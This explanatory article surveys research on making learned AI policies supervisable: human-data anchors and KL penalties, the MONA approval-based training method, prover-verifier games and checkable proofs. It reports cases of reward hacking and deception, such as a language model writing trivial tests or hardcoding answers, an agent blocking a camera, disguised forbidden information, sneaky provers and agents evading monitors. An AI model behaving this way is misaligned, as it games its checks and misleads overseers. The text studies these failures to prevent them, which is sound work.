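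*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a language model, training it to reproduce the policies that the piKL formula gives, with an older imitation network as the anchor. The trained model beat Cicero, Meta's earlier Diplomacy program, using an estimated 1.5 per cent as much training data. This result measures playing strength and does not show that people find the new agent easier to follow.

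### Thirty minutes of human driving

The need for human data looked like a serious limit when anchors required hundreds of thousands of games. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how little human data is enough for simulated driving. Their cars earned +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. This reward does not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

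The researchers trained anchors on different amounts of recorded driving, then ran 20 billion steps of self-play with a penalty for departing from the anchor. They tested the resulting policies among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys, and compared them with SMART, a system based on imitation:

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
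| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data reduced them little further. Severe collisions also became rarer. In a comparison of two policies, 23.3 per cent of at-fault collisions involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour for the policy without an anchor, against 2.0 per cent for the policy with one.

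The anchored cars left the road more often and took longer to arrive, averaging 64 steps instead of 38, or 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8 at ten steps a second. Whether the delay is a loss depends on what the designers wanted. Discounting makes an optimised policy favour early arrival even when there is no need for it, and the anchor partly corrects this.

A closer match to human driving also did not mean safer driving. SMART, trained on all 52 days of data, scored highest for how closely its driving matched the recordings (0.755, against 0.725 for cars anchored to 30 minutes of data), but it caused more than twice as many collisions as those cars. The replayed vehicles could not react and no human driver took part, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how well such cars would drive among people. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored cars' at-fault collision rate rose to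 between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

Cornelisse and colleagues reversed the divergence, using *D*<sub>KL</sub>(τ ‖ π). This version is large when a policy stops doing things that people do, but it can stay small when the policy adds things that people never do. If a policy copied people half the time and otherwise did something no person ever does, its reversed divergence would be at most log 2, or 0.69, while the original divergence would be infinite. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical in their games, but a supervisor who worries about occasional bizarre actions has reason to prefer the original.

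### The same penalty in language models

Developers of language models use the same formula, usually with β in place of λ and with whole responses as the actions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on control theory in 2005 and 2007, which researchers applied to language models in 2019. The anchor, called the reference model, is often the model after it has been trained to imitate example answers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is used because the reward comes from a second network that predicts human preferences, and a policy that maximises this reward alone may exploit the network's errors. The penalty is therefore meant more to limit reward hacking than to make the model familiar.

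The penalty does not always prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a model on scores from a weak judge, itself a language model, with no penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking in every case. The three-action example suggests that this can happen because a penalty weak enough to allow large real improvements also allows answers that the weak judge overrates.

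Where a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics, many developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, omits it on the grounds that a model must move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length. Olmo 3's developers, quoted in Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, call removing it common practice. DeepSeek's developers kept the penalty in V3.2, released in December 2025, but adjusted its weight by subject. They noted that a very weak penalty, or none, often works best for mathematics.

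Dropping the penalty can hurt performance. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without it learned faster on visual reasoning problems, but its performance later declined, and it did worse on general tests than a model trained with the penalty. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), however, a strong penalty held accuracy down, although it delayed the collapse of training.

Some developers therefore keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a recent version of the model in training, as in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets work better than gradually weakening the penalty while keeping the reference fixed.

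Resetting the reference may help performance, but it undoes the link with human behaviour. If each round reaches its best policy and the values stay the same, ten rounds at λ = 1 produce the same policy as one round at λ = 0.1. In the three-action example, the strange action's probability would rise from 0.01 to 0.99, although no single round would move the policy far from its current reference. A supervisor told that a model "stayed close to its reference" needs to know which reference the developers used and how often they replaced it.

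### Common behaviour and understandable behaviour

An anchor describes what people usually do in situations that the network treats as similar. A supervisor has to judge one particular situation, and may have information about it that the network lacks.

Suppose two aircraft are converging near a military zone on their left. The zone is normally closed, so the recorded controllers almost always turned an aircraft to the right. Today the zone is open and there is a thunderstorm on the right. Those two facts are enough to justify a left turn, though it is very rare in the records, and they make the usual right turn wrong. If the state includes the zone and the weather, and the records contain enough days like this one, the anchor will favour the left turn too. Otherwise the penalty will push the system to turn right, towards the storm.

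Even a policy anchored perfectly to human behaviour can differ from an individual supervisor's choices. Suppose half of all controllers turn the slower aircraft and half turn the faster one. A policy that does each half the time has zero divergence from the controllers' overall behaviour, yet a controller who always turns the slower aircraft would disagree with it half the time.

The Diplomacy tournament provides some evidence that human-like and understandable behaviour can differ. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to review anonymous games by the four agents. The first expert thought the version of Diplodocus trained with the heavier penalties was the most human-like agent, but also the one they least wanted to work with. This expert preferred the other version and found it easier to anticipate, calling it "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances". The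 third expert also admired that version, partly for moves that were stronger than those a person would be expected to make. The second expert considered it very weak. Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement, and three people are too few to establish a general pattern.

The choice of which people the anchor imitates also matters. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built a Hanabi agent from games on one popular website and tested it with 56 people of varying skill. These people averaged 17.2 points with the agent and 14.5 with a human expert they did not know, but the standard errors are too large to be confident in the difference. The 14 who called themselves experts scored higher with another expert (23.1) than with the agent (19.3). The researchers suggest that experts share a few well-known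 sets of conventions and tend to play on other websites. If so, the agent stayed close to people who played differently from these experts.

Hu and colleagues suggest adapting anchors to individual players in future work. The driving result makes this look more feasible, but half an hour of driving, recorded ten times a second, gives about 18,000 data points, while each controller in the MAHALO experiment supplied only 36 solved conflicts. In air traffic control, a personal anchor would probably have to start from a group's records and adjust gradually to the individual controller.

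Designers could also use the anchor after training to flag proposals that people seldom make. These would have a low anchor probability, and the display could explain only them. This would help the controller with the left turn through the open zone, but the right turn into the storm would not be flagged.

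## Rewarding only the steps an overseer approves

An anchor policy favours what controllers usually do, even when the usual turn leads into a storm. Designers can instead reward a system for actions that someone who knows the circumstances considers good.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this approach in 2014 under the name *approval-directed agents*. A later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, describes an agent that picks the action its human operator would, on reflection, rate highest. A goal-directed agent instead tries to maximise a formula for how good the outcome is. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed program plays the move its operator would rate highest after thinking about it. The approval-directed program can therefore improve only as far as its operator can recognise a good move.

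In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). One of their trials of MONA was the test-writing experiment, in which a language model learned to set itself easy tests.

### Two training objectives

At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the expected return, which adds all later rewards to the next one, *R<sub>t+1</sub>*. MONA favours the action that maximises

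*R<sub>t+1</sub>* + *F<sub>t</sub>*

where *F<sub>t</sub>* is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards do not appear. The optimisation is "myopic" because it covers a single step, as if γ were zero. The approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer looks ahead on the agent's behalf.

In the test-writing task, the reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code that has to pass them. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests earn 0.09 and the model's code then earns 0.60, while trivial tests earn 0.08 and the code earns 1.00. Without discounting, ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total is higher, at 1.08 against 0.69. MONA trains the test-writing step on the reward for the tests alone, so it favours thorough tests, at 0.09 against 0.08.

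Adding step-by-step approval to ordinary training is therefore not enough. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that people who use "process supervision" to train reasoning models typically reward individual steps but still optimise the sum of those rewards. In the main experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards for the same steps, but only ordinary training, which passed later rewards back to earlier steps, produced multi-step reward hacking.

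### What the agent has an incentive to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about *control incentives*. They draw the task as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An action affects the state, and each state affects the reward at that step and the next state. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises.

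Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise all later rewards, each of which the present action can affect through the chain of states that follows. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so the agent has an incentive to control these two and the state that determines them, but no later state or reward.

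Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look more useful than it is. The theorem also doesn't guarantee what a trained policy will do, because it covers only what training encourages. A step approved for good reasons may happen to set up a hack that the next step can exploit.

MONA finds an optimal policy if the overseer's forecasts match what the best possible policy would go on to earn. If the forecasts instead match what an expert would earn by taking over after the step, the trained policy earns at least as much as the expert. Both results assume that training finds the best action in every state, and they measure success by the reward as the designers wrote it.

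The grid with a diagonal passage shows how a policy can improve on its overseer. Suppose the overseer doesn't know about the passage and forecasts the length of the remaining journey by counting ordinary steps. At the start, moving right and moving up both score −1 − 9 = −10, so nothing directs the policy towards the passage. At the entrance, the diagonal step scores −1 − 4 = −5 and an ordinary step scores −1 − 5 = −6, so a policy that happens to get there takes the passage. A policy that tossed a coin at every tie would reach the entrance in 6 cases out of 16, whereas a policy given ordinary training would learn to go there every time. If the overseer notices the passage and corrects the forecasts, a policy trained with MONA will learn to go there too. But if the passage is a simulator bug, the MONA policy will still exploit it from the entrance, because the gain comes in a single step.

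### Widening the spotlight or staying inside it

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. AlphaGo showed that reinforcement learning can find strategies outside that area. Research on *scalable oversight* aims to widen the spotlight by helping overseers tell good behaviour from bad in harder cases, whereas MONA is designed to keep the agent within the existing one.

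Widening the range of behaviour that overseers can understand preserves more of what optimisation can discover, but that range may not grow as fast as the agent's abilities, and overseers might not notice when the agent has moved beyond it. Keeping the agent within the range demands less of them, because they don't have to recognise a harmful plan as long as they give its opening steps less approval than steps whose purpose they understand. Designers can also combine the two approaches. Lindner told Filan he often imagines using MONA with assisted overseers, who might be able to judge longer steps accurately.

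An anchor policy also restricts the agent, but Farquhar and colleagues object that distance from an initial policy has no direct connection with how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. Approval addresses these concerns more directly, but it requires someone to judge the steps.

### Writing tests, then code

The test-writing experiment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1,149 short Python problems, 649 of them for training. The model wrote ten tests for each problem, and a fixed copy of the model scored their validity and correctness. The trained model then wrote code, which earned a reward for the share of those tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

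After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way wrote ten copies of one test for a sorting problem, in which the list was already in order. Its function returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA used Python's built-in sorting function. The MONA model's measured reward was lower overall, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Filan asked why the model trained with MONA had avoided trivial tests, since they are as correct as thorough ones and should earn the same approval. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably rated comprehensive ones somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He also did not expect the trained model to start out writing trivial tests, in which case nothing would push it towards them. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

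MONA's success here may therefore depend on an overseer who slightly prefers the better step. Lindner considers this realistic, because a person who could not fully judge a set of tests would still find ten identical ones odd. Both methods used the same scorer, so its preference alone cannot explain why their results differed. Ordinary training gave up some approval for a much larger reward later, and the loss of approval was small because the tests had a low weight.

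### Blocking a camera

The second task uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. The run ends when a camera detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice.

For this task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that behaves as intended. They then varied the horizon, which is the number of steps over which the agent optimised, and added random errors to the approval. With accurate approval, the agent learned the intended behaviour at a horizon of one step but learned to block the camera at a longer one. Large errors made the agent less reliable at a horizon of one, but a somewhat longer horizon still gave good performance without hacking.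 The horizon could safely be longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. In practice, designers would have to choose the horizon without knowing how many steps a hack takes.

In another test, the researchers started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behaviour. Because the agent already knew the hack, MONA must have changed what training rewarded, not just kept the agent from discovering the hack.

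In a third task, ordinary training led a language model to pass itself forbidden information about loan applicants in disguised form, and MONA prevented this.

### Replacing perfect approval with a learned approver

A real overseer cannot calculate approval from a known solution. Judging a million training steps at ten seconds each would take a person about 2,800 hours. Designers would probably need a model that learns to predict the overseer's approval from a smaller number of judgements.

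Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a simple version in March 2026. It used two classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The difference between the two predictions served as the approval. The table compares the best run with the original results:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
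|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. They confirm the published contrast but are not an independent replication, because Heath did not repeat the full training runs.

The last row comes from a small pilot. The classifiers learned from 512 examples, and the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most configurations had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that the learned approver was safe. The low rate of intended behaviour is equally weak evidence that learned approval cannot work, because longer training might raise that rate, though it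 might also bring the hacking back.

### Can overseers forecast what will be useful?

The argument for MONA is that training on later outcomes encourages steps whose purpose overseers cannot see, and MONA removes that encouragement. The agent can still learn useful plans, because overseers can forecast which steps will help. Any remaining reward hacking has to fit into one step, where overseers can catch it more easily. The last part of the argument is that avoiding harmful strategies nobody understands is worth losing some good ones.

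People can often recognise a good plan they would not have thought of. Lindner told Filan that he finds research proposals much easier to evaluate than to write, and expects his feedback could train an agent to do better research than he does. The camera experiment also suggests that forecasts can be useful even if they are not very accurate.

Safety also depends on how overseers make their forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, overseers consider how they would finish the task themselves and approve an action if it would help them. This restricts the agent to plans that the overseers could carry out. In the second, overseers judge how useful an action would be if the agent carried on, without observing what it does next. The researchers expect this method to be right in many cases. In the least safe, overseers let the agent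 finish in the real environment and use the final reward to calculate the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers based approval on the results that a frozen model achieved by finishing the task, multi-step reward hacking returned.

Better forecasts can therefore make training less safe. Filan described a problem that arises when overseers correctly foresee a high reward but not the bad means of getting it. They might approve an agent's plan to set up a company, for example, because they can tell that it will make a profit but not that it will do so dishonestly. Overseers who knew less would see nothing special in the first step of the hack and give it no extra approval, while those who understood the hack would reject it. Lindner thought this problem unlikely when people simply imagine what will happen, but agreed that it could occur if they relied on a prediction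 market, where traders bet on the outcome and may know about a hack that the overseers have missed.

An air traffic instructor could fall into the middle zone by judging a late turn in a simulator whose aircraft turn faster than real ones. The instructor would approve the turn, and a policy trained with MONA would learn the same dangerous turn as one trained the ordinary way. An instructor who relied on experience instead would be more likely to rate the turn low.

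Overseers can also be wrong about the future when no tool misleads them. Filan cites Richard Ngo's 2020 objection about an AI system that writes a book. After reading the first paragraph, the overseer imagines a finished book that will sell well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could score best even under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it, because each step towards it would have to earn approval on its own. The theorem does not establish this claim about how training usually goes.

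### Harm in a single step

Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking *multi-step* if it needs at least two steps, none of which would have been enough alone. MONA does not address hacks that need only one step. For example, in the test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for length discouraged this, but MONA did not. Telling users what they want to hear is another one-step hack, since a single flattering answer can earn a chatbot a high rating.

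The researchers expect single-step hacks to be easier to detect because the agent has fewer ways to deceive its overseers and less chance to reach situations they have never seen. This is plausible, but it depends on what counts as a step. An agent that does research for a day before anyone evaluates it can do a great deal in one step. Lindner told Filan that designers might instead evaluate the agent's approach after an hour. He would choose the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan from which people could not recover. This requires a good estimate of what the model can do in an hour, which is harder to make as models improve.

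In some jobs, even a single step can be dangerous. In air traffic control, for example, one wrong heading can put two aircraft on a collision course. MONA would discourage that heading only if the overseer recognised the danger during training, so a controller may still need to approve individual headings when the system is in use.

### Good strategies that MONA would miss

Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because experts did not foresee its value. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because a top player might have given the move a reasonable rating. Lee Sedol thought hard about it when he returned to the board, and commentators found it unusual but seemed to begin to understand it. Filan thought some of the new opening moves Go programs have discovered were better examples, since people may need to look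 about ten moves ahead to see why they work.

To measure the loss, Filan suggested training a Go program using approval from a program about as strong as a good amateur, then seeing how far the trained program surpassed its overseer. Lindner expected that it would be unable to learn some exceptional moves, but that a program trained with good approval might still become significantly superhuman.

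Such an experiment would measure only how much MONA lowers performance, because the reward in Go is exact and there is no reward hack to avoid. When the reward is inexact, a lower score may accompany better work, as it did in the test-writing task. Whether MONA's benefits outweigh the lost performance therefore depends on how much designers trust the reward. If an air traffic system's reward leaves out how controllers share delays among flights, the system could benefit from an overseer who knows how they do it. But the same overseer might also reject a better method because it was unfamiliar.

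A strategy that overseers approve may still seem strange to the person who supervises it later. During training, overseers can take hours or commission research, while a controller has seconds. Experts might approve an unusual early turn after discussing it at length, but the controller on duty would still need to learn why the system makes it.

### When to use MONA

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They advised developers to watch more closely for reward hacking and correct the reward when they found it. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers could not trust a monitor to catch them all. If ordinary training penalises whatever a monitor detects, an agent may learn to evade the monitor and continue the behaviour. They expected the case for MONA to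 strengthen as systems grew more capable and people became less able to judge their work, so the advice may not apply to later models.

Some common training methods already resemble MONA. Lindner told Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically optimises one chatbot response at a time, based on a judgement of that response. Developers' choice between rewarding the final result and rewarding each stage matters more for agents that work through many steps.

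There is little evidence on such agents. In June 2025, Lindner said that the team had wanted more realistic demonstrations, but that training language models over several steps had been difficult when they began. He expected that this had become much easier, and he most wanted to see MONA tested on an agent that people were seriously trying to make good at its job. Heath's extension used the small grid again, so it does not provide that test.

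Developers may also have little incentive to try MONA. They can often correct the reward hacking they notice in easier ways. When they haven't noticed any, MONA will seem only to lower their scores, unless they have a separate measure of quality, such as the high-quality tests in the coding experiment.

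## Turning a learned result into something a person can check

MONA limits a system to steps that an overseer can judge in advance. Designers can instead let a system find a result by any means, but require the result in a form that a person can check. For example, a person can confirm by hand that 89 × 97 = 8,633 without knowing how a computer found the two factors.

Mathematicians now face an extreme version of this situation. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. No person could read that much. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops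 Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he does not yet understand the proof.

A person can know how a system reached its answer and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an explanation, which describes the model's reasoning whether or not it is correct, from a checkable solution, which lets a reader judge the answer without considering how the model found it. The paper calls this second property "legibility", but *checkability* is clearer because the legibility of robot motion concerns guessing the robot's goal.

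An air traffic controller can check a heading on a display that projects two flights forward and marks their closest approach. The display gives no reason for choosing that heading over another, whereas the explanations that researchers have shown to controllers do.

### Completeness and soundness

Checkability involves a *prover*, which supplies solutions, and a *verifier*, a weaker judge that accepts or rejects them. The verifier can be a person or a program. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define it by two conditions:

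- **Completeness:** whenever the prover's solution is correct, the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including any that someone wrote to deceive it.

Each condition is trivial to meet alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Kirchner and colleagues also required the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee drop this requirement because a system can fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to others. Kim and Lee's version suits a supervisor better, because a system that proposes a bad heading one time in twenty may be usable if the controller reliably recognises the bad headings.

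People also make mistakes while checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses how these mistakes affect a review made up of many small checks. One example is a shortcut for checking the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). The reviewer multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. If the product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

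After five such checks, a wrong product has at most a 3 per cent chance (1/32) of surviving. But if the reviewer mistakenly rejects a correct product in 2 per cent of checks, a correct product passes all five only 90 per cent of the time. With ten checks, the figures fall to 0.1 per cent and 82 per cent. More checking therefore improves soundness but reduces completeness.

The calculation requires knowing how likely each check is to expose an error. If a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements and violates one, checking a requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the problem. Anyone who approves a policy after checking a sample of situations can miss rare failures for the same reason. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc tested their approach only on language models, so it is not known how reliably people would carry out the checks.

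### How a prover-verifier game works

Anil and colleagues proposed training for checkability in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Their prover and verifier were both language models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. Each round had three stages:

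1. The researchers train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers, taken from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. It learns to give correct solutions higher scores.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning, telling it at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.
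3. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones, and add the new solutions to the next verifier's training data.

The sneaky prover exposes weaknesses in the verifier, and the next verifier is trained to correct them. The helpful prover has to write solutions that increasingly strict verifiers will still accept.

In the most successful version, the prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem. A helpful prover whose solution scores 0.8 above average receives +0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. The signs are reversed for a sneaky prover. Any solution that scores below average receives −1. A helpful prover can therefore be penalised less for a persuasive wrong solution than for an unpersuasive right one. This seems perverse, but training went worse when the researchers put correctness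 first. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning any mathematics.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game's ideal outcome, in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can, is equivalent to completeness and soundness. The proof assumes a prover that can produce any solution, and training real networks is not guaranteed to reach this outcome. In practice, a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. Poorly chosen training settings may explain both failures.

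### The legibility tax

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to reach correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. The decline was steepest on problems the model often got wrong, where supervisors most need to check its work.

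With the prover-verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The result is encouraging because making solutions checkable for a small model also made them checkable for people, even though nobody had trained the prover on human judgements.

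The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, so the training that made solutions clearer also made deception more skilful. This second finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

Training the prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. Kim and Lee put the accuracy of the prover from the game at 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the one trained only for correctness. These scores are out of date, since current models solve such problems easily. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss in accuracy a *legibility tax*, but they thought their method might overstate it because their prover used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. A person who had to solve a problem without any rough work, writing only sentences fit for a stranger to read, would probably also make more mistakes.

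### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a second model to turn the rough work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a *solver* only to reach correct answers, then froze it and trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions. The translator earns reward for convincing a verifier while keeping the solver's final answer. A *sneaky translator* receives the true answer and must argue for a different one.

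They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and justify | 22.3% |

Translation lowered the score by about one problem in the whole test, so on this measure the tax disappeared. The comparison with the joint method is less clear because Kim and Lee did not let the joint model reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge may be another main cause of its low score. Both methods also used small models that were already old in 2026.

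Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time, but the steps leading to it may be quite different. They tested no human readers, so the experiment shows that translation preserves accuracy, but not that it makes solutions easier for people to check.

In one example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator works out the same numbers but answers 126. The faithful solution is short and tidy, but it leaves out the addition, the only step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. A reader can supply that step here, but might not be able to in a harder problem.

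The translator also inherits the solver's errors, and in this test 43 per cent of the answers it had to write up were wrong. Kim and Lee penalised it in training for making wrong answers unusually convincing, but in use it has no correct answers to compare against and would have to detect the errors itself.

### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A policy that steers aircraft outputs headings without written reasoning for a person to check. Designers can replace the network with a simpler policy that people can read. One common form is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the other aircraft less than eight miles away?" Each answer leads to another question or to an action.

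A decision tree trained to copy the network from records of its actions will make small mistakes, which lead to situations that the network never reached and for which there are no examples. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani et al., 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that collects the missing examples by letting the tree act. After a first round with the network in control, the latest tree performs the task and the algorithm records the states the tree reaches. The network then supplies the action it would have taken in each state. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new tree, and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the tree that performs best.

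VIPER also concentrates on the states where a mistake would be costly. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents acting together, gives the weight of a state *s* as

*V*(*s*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the return that the network would earn from that state, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return if it first took action *a*. The weight is the cost of the worst possible action. If the worst heading would cost 100 when two aircraft are converging and 1 when the sky is empty, the converging aircraft will appear 100 times as often in the tree's training data.

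The same quantities determine how much performance the tree loses. Over a run of *T* steps, the expected loss of return is

*T* · average of [*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, tree's action)]

with the average taken over the states that the tree visits. Suppose one tree departs from the network in 10 steps out of 100, at a cost of 0.1 each time. It loses 1 in total. Another departs in a single step that costs 20, and loses 20, although it agrees with the network 99 per cent of the time. A supplier who reports only how often the tree matches the network has therefore not shown that the tree is safe.

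The loss also depends on how large a tree the designers allow. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those from an earlier method that ignored the cost of mistakes, but still do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Trees grow quickly because each question usually compares one number with a fixed limit. If the state contains the distances of aircraft A and B from a crossing point, a tree needs many questions to approximate "Is A closer than B?" If designers add the difference between the two distances to the state, the tree needs only one.

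The tree's size determines who can check it. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endings. A controller with enough time can follow the ten questions that led to one heading, but someone approving the whole policy must consider all 1,024 endings. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that people can always trace which rules in a VIPER tree led to an action, but cannot work through a deep tree themselves. The tree must also be the policy that runs. If it is only displayed while the network chooses the headings, the supervisor has approved a different policy from the one in use.

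### Teaching experts what the system has learned

Simplifying a policy may remove the discoveries that made it worth having. Designers can instead leave the policy unchanged and teach the supervisor. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human examples. They extracted concepts that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge and found positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving them.

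The study shows that people can learn at least some machine discoveries, which is evidence against treating every strange move as permanently beyond supervision. But the pupils were four of the world's best chess players, and chess has exact rules and a program known to be stronger than they are. Learning to find AlphaZero's moves also differs from learning to recognise its mistakes. If an air traffic system had learned an unsafe habit in a faulty simulator, similar lessons could teach controllers to approve that habit. Controllers may also need new lessons whenever developers retrain the policy.

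### Proofs that a machine checks

A proof checker is much less likely to accept an invalid proof than a person or a small language model is. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks each step of a proof against basic logical rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. People can then trust the result of the check almost regardless of how long the proof is or how reliable the system that wrote it is.

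Software engineers can use the same approach to prove that a program has a certain property, which used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude turned existing tests, which run a library on many generated inputs, into precise statements that cover every input up to a limit. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, reports about 180 million lines of proof in total and about 600,000 in a typical proof. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so no person had to read them.

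People still have to read the statement that was proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes. They establish that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, in a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. They do not establish that the program does its job, so an image viewer that showed a blank screen for every picture could pass.

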